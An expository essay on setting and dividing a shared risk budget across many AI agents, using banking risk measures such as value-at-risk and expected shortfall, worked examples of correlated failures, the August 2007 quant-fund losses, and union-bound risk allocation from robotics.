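# Allocating a shared risk budget across many AI agents

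## Agents, losses, caps and a shared budget

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with consequences outside itself, such as making payments, placing orders or changing code. Organisations that run many agents usually give each one its own limit, such as a maximum payment. A shared risk budget instead limits the combined harm the agents may cause. Whoever sets it needs a way to estimate that harm in advance and to decide how much of the budget each agent may use.

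*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each manages one product line and may place supplier orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure over a trading day, and on an ordinary day the agents buy at different times and stay well below that. Then all fifty receive a price-spike alert from the same supplier. Buying now is sensible for each agent, and every order passes its own check. Fifty maximum-size orders would commit $2.5 million, ten times the company's tolerance. In Mohammadi's simulation, most orders are smaller and the company recovers about three quarters of an average order's value, but exposure under the per-agent limits still averages 2.4 times the tolerance.

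None of the fifty checks compares anything with the $250,000. The company could add one that does, since it owns all the agents. If fifty separate companies each ran one agent of the same make, no owner would have much reason to check the total, and an insurer that covers all of them, or a regulator, might have to do it. "Fleet" here means all the agents whose joint harm someone wants to bound, whether they have one owner or many.

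### Why finance is the place to look

Bank supervisors met this problem first. In a speech as head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, Crockett (2000) distinguished two kinds of supervision. The speech, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, describes micro-prudential supervision as judging each bank on its own and trying to keep it from failing. Macro-prudential supervision treats the financial system as a portfolio of banks and tries to keep large parts of it from failing at once. Crockett thought the micro-prudential approach still predominated, and summed it up as "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". The fifty order limits rest on the same assumption, applied to agents instead of institutions.

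Crockett had two objections to the dictum. It may aim too high, because the occasional failure of a single bank is not the problem. It may also deliver too little, because steps that are prudent for one bank can do damage when all banks take them. A bank protects itself by cutting its exposure as prices fall, but if every bank does so, prices fall further. The purchasing agents are in much the same position. Crockett also noted that a system-wide standard could require more or less capital overall than a bank-by-bank one, depending on the banks' sizes and how closely their exposures move together. So a shared budget need not mean tighter limits for every agent.

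Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, speaking as Crockett's successor, reported that the wider perspective had gained ground but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles. After the financial crisis, which came a year later, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010) complained in *Measuring Systemic Risk* that capital rules still limited each institution's risk "in isolation". They also pointed out that banks already had tools for doing better. A bank routinely breaks its total risk into contributions from its trading desks, and a financial system's risk could be broken down by bank in the same way. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend the analogy to fleets of AI agents, though they doubt that all of the tools will work there.

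### Measuring a loss

Write L_i for the loss of agent i, meaning the harm it causes over a fixed period such as a day. Nobody knows the figure in advance, so L_i is a random quantity. The fleet's loss is the sum

L = L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n.

A cap is a limit on one agent that a controller can check without looking at the others. A risk budget B is a limit on the whole fleet, of the form

ρ(L) ≤ B,

where ρ is a risk measure, a rule that turns a random loss into a single number. The crudest choice for ρ is the worst loss possible. If the purchasing company counted every order at face value and budgeted that way, only five of its fifty agents could have permission to place a full-size order on any given day, and on most days the restriction would achieve nothing. Risk managers therefore prefer measures that take account of how likely the bad outcomes are, and two of these dominate.

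Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the loss that the fleet exceeds with probability at most 1 − α:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α.

At α = 95%, a VaR of $250,000 means that the loss has at least a 95% probability of staying at or below $250,000. VaR does not measure how far the loss could exceed that amount. Acharya and colleagues say this is why VaR failed to capture the potential losses on highly rated mortgage-era securities, whose bad outcomes lay beyond the threshold.

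Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. In symbols it is the average of VaR over all the levels above α:

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1.

The international market-risk standard published by the BIS now requires banks that use their own models to compute ES daily at the 97.5% level, both for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses such a model. Adoption has been slow. The European Commission is delaying its version by three years to see how the United States and Britain apply the same standards, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026).

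### What a risk measure should satisfy

The case for ES over VaR goes back to Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who proposed four properties and called any measure with all four "coherent". With losses counted as positive numbers, the four axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if L_1 ≤ L_2 in every outcome, then ρ(L_1) ≤ ρ(L_2). An agent that never does more harm than another never gets a higher risk figure.
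- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any h > 0. If every loss an agent can cause doubles, its risk doubles.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L − m) = ρ(L) − m for any fixed sum m. A dollar set aside against an agent's losses lowers its risk by a dollar.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L_1 + L_2) ≤ ρ(L_1) + ρ(L_2). Two agents together never rate worse than the sum of their separate ratings.

Nagaraj and Lee expect one axiom, translation invariance, to fail for agents. The axiom depends on capital, a buffer measured in the same unit as the loss. It works in banking because a later payment can make up for lost money, but no payment can make a disclosed secret private again. The axiom looks safe enough for a fleet of agents that only buys supplies.

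Subadditivity is the property that matters most for a shared budget. If a firm gives each activity a limit in terms of ρ, the limits sum to B, and ρ is subadditive, then checking each activity against its limit is enough to keep the firm's total risk within B. Without subadditivity, the total can exceed B even when every activity is within its limit. VaR is not subadditive, and Heath, a co-author of the 1999 paper, concluded in his talk *Coherent Measures of Risk* that VaR "does not allow risk limits to be allocated among activities in a firm".

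Artzner and colleagues also showed that a coherent measure amounts to a stress test. The measure is the largest average loss across a set of probability models for what might happen. For ES at the 95% level, the set contains every model that gives each outcome at most 20 times its actual probability (20 is 1 divided by 5%). This gives a quick way to check ES by hand.

### Two agents that each fail 4% of the time

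Suppose two agents each lose 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise, and assume for now that their failures are independent. At the 95% level, each agent has a VaR of 0 because it loses nothing 96% of the time. The probability that neither agent loses anything is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%. This is below 95%, so their joint VaR is 100, even though their individual VaRs add up to 0.

ES behaves better. For one agent, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, which gives

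ES = (4% × 100 + 1% × 0) / 5% = 80.

The stress-test version agrees: make the failure 20 times as likely, so that it has a probability of 80%, and the average loss is 80. For the pair, both agents fail with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, and exactly one fails with probability 7.68%. The worst 5% of cases therefore holds all of the double failures and enough single ones to fill the rest:

ES = (0.16% × 200 + 4.84% × 100) / 5% = 103.2.

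The separate figures sum to 160. Since 103.2 is below that, the pair satisfies subadditivity.

The difference, 160 − 103.2 = 56.8, is the diversification credit, the amount by which joint risk is smaller than the sum of the separate risks. It exists because the two agents seldom fail on the same day. If they always did, they would lose 200 with probability 4%, ES would be 4% × 200 / 5% = 160, and the credit would be zero. Losses that always rise and fall together like this are comonotone, meaning each is a non-decreasing function of one common random factor. The joint ES of comonotone losses equals the sum of their separate ES figures. Because ES is subadditive, joint ES never exceeds that sum, however the agents' failures are related.

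A common shock, one event that raises many agents' losses at once, falls between the two extremes. For example, there might be a 2% chance that a faulty update makes both agents fail, with independent faults bringing each agent's total failure rate back up to 4%. Measured separately, the agents would look the same as before.

| How the two agents fail | Chance that both fail | Joint VaR | Joint ES | Diversification credit (ES) |
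|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.16% | 100 | 103.2 | 56.8 |
| Partly through a common shock | 2.04% | 100 | 140.8 | 19.2 |
| Always together | 4% | 0 | 160 | 0 |

The VaR column moves the wrong way, dropping to 0 for the pair that always fails together, because the chance of any loss is then only 4%. An operator trying to lower the fleet's VaR would therefore have a reason to make the agents fail together. ES can also miss increases in joint failure, though this problem is milder. Once the chance of a double failure reaches 3%, every losing outcome falls within the worst 5% of cases, and ES stays at 160 even if double failures become more likely. A stricter level, such as 99%, would change the point at which this happens.

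How much VaR's lack of subadditivity matters in practice is debatable. Holden (2024), in *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation*, writes that most practitioners report a diversification effect of about 30%, and takes this as a sign that the problem is "mainly academic". That may well be right for a large bank, because VaR is subadditive when losses are jointly normal, and a broad portfolio of ordinary market positions can come fairly close to that. But losses from agents with rare, large failures are far from jointly normal. Such failures cause the problem in the example, where each is slightly too rare to register at the chosen level. Mohammadi acknowledges that VaR is not subadditive and that ES is coherent, but uses VaR to price actions in his own system because operators know it and simulating it takes little computation.

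The exact definition of ES also matters when losses are lumpy. Many papers, including that of Acharya and colleagues, write ES as the average loss given that the loss is at least as large as VaR. This shorthand matches the integral formula for smooth distributions. For one agent in the example, however, VaR is 0, so the shorthand averages over every outcome and gives 4. For the independent pair it gives 102, which breaks subadditivity. The integral formula preserves subadditivity, giving 80 for one agent and 103.2 for the pair.

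Dependence between agents matters more in a larger fleet. A hundred independent agents of this kind have a joint ES of about 853. If all hundred always fail together, their joint ES is 8,000, the sum of their separate figures. A budget of 1,000 covers the joint ES in the first case but only one eighth of it in the second, and testing the agents one at a time cannot show which case applies. Nagaraj and Lee list diversification among the banking ideas that fail for a fleet built on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that many products share), because they argue that the shared model makes the agents' losses comonotone. This is a claim about structure, since the numbers in their paper are illustrative and not measurements of real agents.

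Correlation alone can't settle which assumption is closer, because it averages over all days, most of them uneventful. A budget depends on how likely agents are to have extreme losses together (tail dependence is the limiting version of that probability). Acharya and colleagues found that banks' average returns on the market's worst 5% of days better explained which banks suffered in the 2007–2009 crisis than did beta, the standard measure of how a bank's shares move with the market.

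There are five competing views on how far these tools carry over to agents. The simplest is to use only caps, set so that they sum to the budget. The Euler view, named after the allocation rule that Holden analyses, measures the fleet's joint risk and charges each agent its activity multiplied by the rate at which the joint risk grows with that activity. Acharya and colleagues' work on banks suggests charging each agent for its expected part in a system-wide crisis. Mohammadi would keep a running ledger of the exposure that all the agents have committed, and refuse any action that would make the total exceed the budget. Nagaraj and Lee would reduce what the agents share, above all their dependence on a single foundation model.

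## How agents that keep their own limits can break a shared one

When every agent has kept to its cap and the fleet has still broken its budget, correlation is the usual suspect. But there are four possible causes, and correlation is to blame in only one of them:

- Nobody adds up the caps while the fleet grows.
- The operator set the caps on the assumption that agents fail independently, and they don't.
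- The caps limit each agent's VaR, and separate VaR figures do not give a safe total.
- The losses interact, so that an agent does more harm when other agents are acting too.

These failures can occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a running total deals with uncounted growth but does little about losses that interact.

An imaginary fleet of 100 agents can illustrate all four. Each agent loses 1 unit on a given day with probability 1% and otherwise loses nothing. The cap on each agent is 1 unit, and the fleet's budget is an ES of 10 units at the 99% level.

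### Growth that nobody counts

If the agents fail independently, the fleet loses 1 unit a day on average and has an ES of 4.4, well inside the budget. The operator then adds agents of the same kind, with the same cap and still independent, until there are 1,000. ES rises to 19.3, nearly twice the budget. Diversification still helps, since ES grows only a little over fourfold while the fleet grows tenfold. The only mistake was that nobody compared the growing total with the fixed budget. Mohammadi's purchasing fleet is safe at ten agents and 48 times over its tolerance at a thousand, though a shared price alert contributes to that excess.

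Splitting up the work can have the same result. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a ledger that keeps each task's spending within a budget B. An attacker who divides a goal into n tasks, each with a fresh grant, can still spend nB unless something adds up the budgets across tasks.

An operator can prevent this by setting the agents' caps so that they sum to no more than the shared budget. Total losses then stay within the budget even if every agent fails at once. With caps of 0.1 units, all 100 agents could fail on the same day and lose exactly 10. Correlation can cause a breach only if the operator has let the caps sum to more than the budget, on the grounds that the agents seldom fail together. In the example, the caps sum to 100 against a budget of 10, so the operator has claimed a large diversification credit, perhaps without noticing.

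### The same caps under three kinds of dependence

Whether the fleet should get that credit depends on how likely its agents are to fail together. The rows below keep the same 100 agents, caps and 1% failure rates, and change only the dependence between agents. In the middle row, a common shock has a 0.5% chance of occurring each day and makes every agent fail. Each agent's chance of failing on a day without the shock must then drop to 0.5025% to keep its total failure rate at 1%, because 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5025% = 1%.

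| How the agents fail | Correlation between two agents | Expected fleet loss | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Partly through a 0.5% common shock | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 51.7 |
| Always together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

For the independent fleet, the chance of three failures or fewer is 98.2% and the chance of four or fewer is 99.7%, so VaR is 4. The worst 1% of days consists of the 0.34% with five or more failures and another 0.66% with exactly four, which average 4.4. With the common shock, half of the worst 1% consists of days on which all 100 agents fail. The other half is the worst of the remaining days, with about 3.4 failures on average. Hence

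ES = (0.5% × 100 + 0.5% × 3.4) / 1% = 51.7.

The fleet is now more than five times over budget. This is the one case in which correlation is the culprit.

VaR falls from 4 to 3 to 0 as the danger rises, much as it did for the pair of agents earlier. The expected loss stays at 1, so every failure that moves into the shock comes out of the ordinary days. The shock has a probability of only 0.5%, which places it inside the 1% of cases that VaR leaves out. What remains is a set of unusually quiet days. (The zero in the bottom row is fragile: if the agents failed slightly more than 1% of the time, VaR would jump to 100.)

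*A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) describes the same effect in loan portfolios. As loans become more sensitive to a common factor, VaR first rises, as it should, but at high sensitivities it falls while the probability of a catastrophic loss keeps growing. ES never falls in this way. In the example, the shock is so rare that VaR falls without rising first.

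An operator who watched the fleet would be misled too. There is a 61% chance that the shock never occurs in 100 days, and without it the fleet averages half a failure a day, compared with one a day for the independent fleet, so the more dangerous fleet would have the better record.

### Caps in VaR, and losses that interact

If the caps limit VaR, the fleet can exceed its budget even when the agents' failures are uncorrelated, because VaR is not subadditive. In this example, all 100 agents would meet a VaR limit of zero, but their joint VaR is 4 when they fail independently. The gap disappears when the agents always fail together, so correlation can't be the cause. Limiting ES instead avoids the problem.

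A VaR limit can also miss rare, large losses from a single agent. Nagaraj and Lee used illustrative figures to simulate a customer-service agent with a $2,500 limit on its financial losses. With enough human review and other safeguards, the agent's 99% VaR fell below the limit, but its 99% ES levelled off above it because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000 still got through.

Individual limits can also fail to contain shared risk when losses interact. Suppose that the agents fail independently, but each failure causes a larger loss when others happen on the same day, as when several agents have to sell the same asset and push its price down. One failure loses 1 unit, two lose 2 units each, and three lose 3 each, so k failures lose k² in total. A cap that ignores the other agents can measure only what an agent loses when it fails alone, which is still at most 1 unit. But the fleet's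 expected loss doubles to about 2, and its ES rises from 4.4 to 19.8.

Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar separation in a different way. In their model, each agent passes on a fraction λ of its peers' average loss, which multiplies the fleet's average loss by 1/(1 − λ). When λ is one half, the average loss doubles. If there is no common shock, this raises the average loss of a very large fleet without making it more uncertain. An operator who finds no correlation between agents therefore can't conclude that the fleet's loss will equal the sum of the losses measured for each agent in isolation.

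### What a larger fleet cannot dilute

An operator might hope to reduce risk by replacing a few powerful agents with many small ones. How far this works depends on correlation, and a short calculation gives the limit. Let each of N agents have a loss with variance σ², and let every pair of losses have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of the N variances, each σ², and the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each ρσ². Dividing the total by N to get the average loss divides the variance by N²:

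Var(average loss) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks as the fleet grows, but the term ρ does not depend on N, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². In the fleet with the common shock, ρ is 0.50, and spreading the work over 100 agents lowers the variance about as much as spreading it over two independent ones. Even with ρ at 0.1, a fleet of any size lowers the variance no more than ten independent agents would.

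*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to trading agents built on large language models and puts the floor at about half the variance of a single model. This figure describes how the agents trade, not how much they lose.

Variance counts good and bad surprises alike, so a budget stated in ES needs its own version of the floor. Nagaraj and Lee prove one. Let a common shock cost each agent M on average and occur with probability p, no greater than 1 − α, and let μ be the mean of each agent's independent losses. As the fleet grows, the ES of the average loss approaches

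Mp/(1 − α) + μ.

The expected loss is only Mp + μ. At the 99% level, then, the shock contributes 100 times its expected loss to the ES, however many agents there are. In the example, the fleet with the common shock has an ES of 0.52 units per agent, and adding more agents can lower that only to about 0.50. For independent agents, the ES per agent is 0.044 in a fleet of 100 and 0.019 in a fleet of 1,000, and it approaches 0.01 as the fleet grows.

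### When charges set one agent at a time give the right total

None of this rules out separate limits. A supervisor's job would be much easier if it could assess each agent alone, assign it a fixed charge against the budget, and rely on the charges to add up to the total risk. Bank regulators wanted to do the same for loans, and the theory they used shows when this is possible.

The starting point is *Loan portfolio value* (Vasicek, 2002), which derives the losses of a large loan portfolio in which a single common factor links the borrowers. It extends results from Vasicek's technical notes of 1987 and 1991. A borrower defaults when its assets end up worth less than its debts. The value of those assets depends partly on the common factor, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck.

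To apply the model to agents, give agent i a stress level

Z_i = √r · X + √(1 − r) · ε_i,

where X is the common factor, ε_i is the agent's own luck, and both are independent standard normal variables. High values are bad. The number r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agents share. An agent fails when Z_i passes a threshold, chosen so that this happens with overall probability p. Once X has taken the value x, the probability of failure is

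p(x) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √r · x) / √(1 − r) ),

with Φ the standard normal distribution function. In a very large fleet the agents' own luck averages out, and the share that fails is simply p(X). Reading off the fleet's VaR then takes only one number, the value of X that is exceeded with probability 1 − α.

For agents with p = 1%, the share failing at the 99% level is 1% if r = 0, 7.5% if r = 0.2, and 18.5% if r = 0.55. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation uses r = 0.55. In it, a single agent needs $2,245 of protection, 256 independent agents need $153 each, and 256 agents on one shared model need $782 each. The shared-model fleet is therefore about five times as expensive to protect as the independent one. But comonotone agents would need $2,245 each, so the shared-model fleet keeps about two thirds of its diversification credit. Nagaraj and Lee state that such a fleet earns essentially none, which is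 a stronger claim than their numbers support.

Gordy asked when a bank can set a charge for each loan from that loan's characteristics alone and still hold the right total. He found two conditions: there must be only one common factor, and the portfolio must be very fine-grained, meaning that no loan makes up more than a tiny share of it. Under a VaR standard, the right charge for loan i is its expected loss when the factor is at its bad level x_α:

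c_i = E[L_i | X = x_α].

Under an ES standard it is the expected loss over all values at least that bad, E[L_i | X ≥ x_α].

When each loan is a tiny share of the portfolio, the borrowers' individual luck cancels out, leaving only the expected losses given X. If X is the only common factor and every expected loss rises as X worsens, these losses are comonotone, meaning they all move together. VaR and ES both add up exactly for comonotone losses, so the charge for each loan doesn't depend on the rest of the portfolio. Such a charge gives full credit for diversifying away individual faults but no credit for diversifying against the common factor.

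Fine grain looks like the easier condition to meet, but even a fleet of thousands of agents may fall short of it if a few agents carry much of the risk. Gordy built a portfolio of 600 loans in which the largest tenth made up about 40% of the total, and found that it behaved like 219 equal loans. Risk would be far more concentrated in a fleet where a few agents can move company funds and the rest answer emails. The fine-grained limit is also less accurate when failures are rare. For 200 equal loans with a 1.25% chance of default, the 99.5% VaR was about 10% above the limit. For loans with a 0.06% chance, which well-tested agents presumably resemble, it was about double the limit. The error is manageable, since it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of loans, and Gordy derived an add-on for the whole portfolio that corrects most of it.

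There is no such correction for a second common factor. Gordy called the one-factor assumption "empirically untenable", because business cycles differ between regions. If a bank with American loans buys another American portfolio, its total charge is the sum of the two charges. If it buys a European one, some risk diversifies away, and the right charge for each loan depends on what else the bank holds. For AI agents, foundation models could be the equivalent of regions. An agent on model A adds less risk to a fleet that mostly runs on model B than to one that mostly runs on A. A cloud outage or a false price alert would be another factor, affecting a different group of agents.

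A fleet whose agents all run on the same model and are exposed to the same faults best satisfies the one-factor condition, although it is also the kind of fleet many people fear most. Fixed charges would work fairly well there, if someone could estimate them. In a mixed fleet, they can be too high or too low. Charges that assume all the models have their worst day at once are too high, which is wasteful but safe. Charges calibrated on a well-mixed fleet are too low for an operator that relies on one model, just as Gordy warned that a broad international calibration could understate the capital a regional lender needs.

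Two further differences from banking seem harder to deal with. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the common factor behind many agent failures may be an attacker who, unlike a recession, chooses targets and adapts to the controls. In that case, past failure rates are a poor guide to p(x). The model also assumes that, once X is known, each loss is independent of the others. This rules out interaction, which proved costly for hedge funds in 2007.

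### August 2007

The funds traded shares by computer model, buying some and selling others short in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which each day buys the previous day's losers and shorts its winners. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. These losses were huge for a strategy whose daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, which they thought realistic, the strategy would have lost a little over a quarter of its assets in three days. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date at some of the most successful funds. The American stock market rose on the Tuesday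 and Wednesday.

Khandani and Lo tentatively suggest that one large fund or trading desk had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related credit. The sale moved prices against other funds, which held many of the same positions because they had studied the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk models. As their losses mounted, these funds cut their positions, some by choice and some because they had exceeded limits set by their lenders. The cuts, which Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", moved prices further.

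Several of the four causes contributed. Assets in these strategies had grown to over $160 billion by the start of 2007, and few people realised how crowded the field had become. Each fund spread its money across hundreds of shares, but the funds held similar positions. Interaction probably did the most damage. On Friday 10 August the simulated strategy gained 5.92%, and it ended the week down only 0.43%. Such a fast recovery makes sense if forced selling had pushed prices down and then stopped, but not if the funds had merely shared a bad judgement about the companies they held. The follow-up paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, supports this with transactions data that show two bursts of selling before the worst losses, one on the morning of 1 August and another from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m.

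Tighter limits on each fund might not have helped, because selling to stay within limits helped spread the losses. Agents told to cut their positions after a loss could spread losses to one another in the same way. Past data would have given little warning either. When Khandani and Lo tested the same strategy on data from August 1998, during the Russian default and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, they found no sign of stress.

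## The case for caps that add up to the budget

An operator can bound its agents' joint risk without knowing how their failures are related. It caps each agent's expected shortfall (ES) so that the caps sum to no more than the shared budget. The agents' joint ES then stays within the budget however their losses depend on each other.

The proof needs only subadditivity. Let c_i be the cap on agent i's ES, with all ES figures at the same level, and let the caps sum to at most B. Splitting off one agent at a time gives

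ES(L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n) ≤ ES(L_1) + ES(L_2 + … + L_n) ≤ … ≤ ES(L_1) + … + ES(L_n) ≤ c_1 + … + c_n ≤ B.

ES is subadditive, meaning the fleet's ES can't exceed the sum of the agents' ES. At the 99% level, the fleet's ES is its average loss on its worst 1% of days, which equals the sum of the agents' average losses on those same days. Each agent's average loss on those days can't exceed its average loss on its own worst 1% of days, which is the agent's ES.

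A rule that ignores dependence between agents' losses cannot guarantee the budget B if its caps sum to more than B. Every agent might run at its cap with comonotone losses, and joint ES would then exceed B.

Caps that add up to the budget let the operator test agents one at a time, without data on joint failures, which are rare. Separate owners can each keep to a cap without showing one another their records. If half the fleet moves to the same foundation model overnight, any estimate of correlation is out of date, but the bound still holds as long as each agent's own ES stays within its cap.

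### Averages and failure probabilities

The expected loss of a fleet always equals the sum of its agents' expected losses, so caps on expected loss that add up to the budget waste none of it. However, these caps don't limit how much the fleet can lose on a bad day.

For the probability that at least one agent fails, the corresponding rule is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

P(at least one agent fails) ≤ P(agent 1 fails) + … + P(agent n fails).

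The right-hand side counts a day with two failures twice, so it can overstate the probability but never understate it. This also holds however the agents' failures depend on each other. The table applies all three rules to the earlier pair of agents, each of which loses 100 with probability 4%.

| Quantity | Sum of the separate figures | Independent failures | Partly through a common shock | Always together |
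|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 8% | 7.84% | 5.96% | 4% |
| ES at 95% | 160 | 103.2 | 140.8 | 160 |

The union bound is almost exact for independent agents and loosest for agents that always fail together. The reverse is true for ES. If independent agents have failure probabilities that sum to S, the union bound overstates the chance of any failure by at most S²/2, which is negligible when S is 0.1%. The union bound can therefore work very well in a field where failures are rare and mostly independent, but that is little evidence of how much stricter than necessary ES caps would be there. The union bound also doesn't distinguish a day with a hundred failures from a day with one, so it suits a mission that any single failure would ruin, but not a budget for total harm.

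### How planners split a probability of failure

Engineers who plan movements for robots and aircraft have used the union bound to divide up risk for nearly two decades. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams (2008) considered a controller that can't rule out failure because the disturbances it faces can be any size. The user sets a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of violating any constraint over the whole plan to S. The planner then splits S into shares Δ_i, one for each constraint, that add up to at most S.

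An equal split is usually wasteful. In one of Ono and Williams's examples, a racing driver accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting the wall. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so the driver should take most of that risk at the corner. Their algorithm finds such a split over repeated rounds. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes each round as moving unused risk from some constraints to those that are using their full share.

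In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2009), Ono and Williams extended the method to several agents. Two unmanned aircraft fight a forest fire, one dropping water and the other watching the fire, and the loss of either ends the mission. Both do better work at low altitude, where the risk is higher, but the water tanker gains more. The planner announces a price p for risk, and each agent picks the share Δ_i that minimises

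J_i(Δ_i) + pΔ_i,

where J_i is the agent's cost of doing its job with that much risk. If the agents together ask for more than S, the price goes up. If they ask for less, it goes down. At the price where demand equals S, the split gives the lowest total cost that the sum of shares allows. With eight agents this took 37.5 seconds of computing, against 318.5 seconds for solving the whole problem centrally. Ono and Williams assume that no constraint ties one agent's plan to another's, but they do not need to assume that the agents fail independently. Control engineers still start from the same split, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

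More recent experiments suggest that reallocating unused shares matters more than choosing a good initial split. Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, gave teams of five or ten simulated agents a shared budget for the risk they accumulate by passing close to obstacles. A fixed equal split failed at every budget because some agents had to cross more dangerous ground than their share allowed. When the planner could move risk between agents, it succeeded nearly every time except at the tightest budget, and three different starting splits did about equally well. At the tightest budget, a simple transfer from agents with a surplus to agents with a deficit succeeded in about three quarters of cases, and a price-based method did better. Neither method is certain to find a workable split when one exists.

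An operator of AI agents could re-split ES caps in the same way, and the guarantee would still hold as long as the caps never sum to more than the budget. But an agent uses up its share when it takes a risk, even if no loss follows. Suppose an agent with a 1% share takes an action in the morning that has a 1% chance of failing, and nothing goes wrong. If the operator treats the share as unused and grants it again for the afternoon, the agent's chance of failing that day is nearly 2%. Re-splitting also requires someone to track all the caps, although that person still needs no information about dependence.

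### Two proposals for AI systems

Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, apply the union bound to chains of AI agents that pass work from one to the next. They look for the chain with the lowest VaR, and define a chain's loss as the largest loss of any agent in it, not the sum. For a drone that several agents steer in turn, this loss reflects the drone's closest approach to an obstacle.

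Suppose agent i's loss exceeds some level q with probability a_i, and these probabilities sum to a. By the union bound, the largest loss exceeds q with probability at most a, so the chain's VaR at level 1 − a is at most q. This doesn't require VaR to be subadditive, because Shabadi and Alur divide up the probability of exceeding q rather than adding VaR figures. Their algorithm searches for the division that gives the lowest q. In a navigation task with eight agents per chain and a = 10%, it assigned one agent none of this probability and another 2.3 percentage points. The resulting estimate covered 91.2% of fresh runs, close to the 90% target.

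The bound holds under any dependence, but Shabadi and Alur need independence to prove that it is tight. They argue that independence is reasonable when losses measure how agents behave and not whether they complete the task. This seems too quick. Agents that share a model, or receive the same misleading input, could all behave unsafely while completing their tasks. In a test with artificial losses, the estimates stayed reasonable up to what Shabadi and Alur call a correlation of 0.5. In their formula,

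L_i = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) · X_i,

with C common to all agents and X_i particular to one, ρ is the weight on the common factor. The correlation between two agents is ρ², so a ρ of 0.5 means a correlation of only 0.25. Stronger dependence makes the estimate too cautious, not unsafe.

A less visible weakness is that the formal guarantee requires a lot of data. The theorem includes an allowance for sampling error, which comes to 39 percentage points for the navigation task with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the estimate covers 51% of runs, although the estimate did far better in practice. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point would take about 15 million samples.

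Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, set separate risk budgets for the dataset, hardware and model of a single AI system. They define risk as expected harm, which would add exactly if every harm came from only one of these parts. Because the parts interact, they treat the sum as an approximation and assume that total risk exceeds it by at most ε. If the budgets sum to B and every part stays within its budget, total risk is at most B + ε. To keep total risk within B, the budgets would have to sum to B − ε. Banerjee and Raju do not estimate ε, and they acknowledge that it may not be small in complex systems.

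They also use the union bound to limit the probability δ that any part exceeds its budget at any of T future steps. An equal split allows each part a probability of δ/(3T) at each step. This requires no assumption about dependence between parts or over time, but any error in the estimated probabilities must be smaller than that share. With δ = 1% and 30 steps, the share is one in 9,000. For a fleet of 100 agents over 30 steps, it would be one in 300,000, and few operators could estimate a failure probability that precisely.

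### What the guarantee costs

Ignoring dependence can leave most of a budget unused. Agents like those in the 100-agent fleet, which lose 1 unit on 1% of days, each have an ES of 1 at the 99% level, so a budget of 20 units has room for 20 of them. If the agents fail independently, those 20 would have a joint ES of only about 2.1, leaving almost nine tenths of the budget unused. The same budget could safely hold nearly 1,050 such agents. Re-splitting the budget can't recover any of the unused part, because each agent needs its whole cap.

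A supporter of caps could reply that it is unfair to compare them with the case where agents fail independently. Under the earlier common shock, which makes all agents fail together on 0.5% of days, the budget allows only 37 agents, so caps that sum to the budget cut the fleet by a little under half. An operator who wrongly assumed independence and ran 1,050 agents would have a joint ES of about 530 units, more than 26 times the budget.

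This is a good argument for caps when a mistake would be disastrous or the agents obviously have a lot in common, but it is much weaker when the agents fail independently. The loss from following the rule ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 50. An operator can't tell where its own case falls without studying how the agents' failures depend on each other, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

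### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- a subadditive risk measure;
- losses that add;
- a fixed number of agents;
- caps that the operator measures under the conditions the fleet will meet.

ES, unlike VaR, satisfies the condition on the risk measure, but ES caps must use the same level as the budget. An agent that fails on 1% of days has an ES of 1 at the 99% level and 0.4 at the 97.5% level. If an operator measured the caps at 97.5%, fifty such agents would appear to fit within a budget of 20, yet their joint ES at 99% could reach 50.

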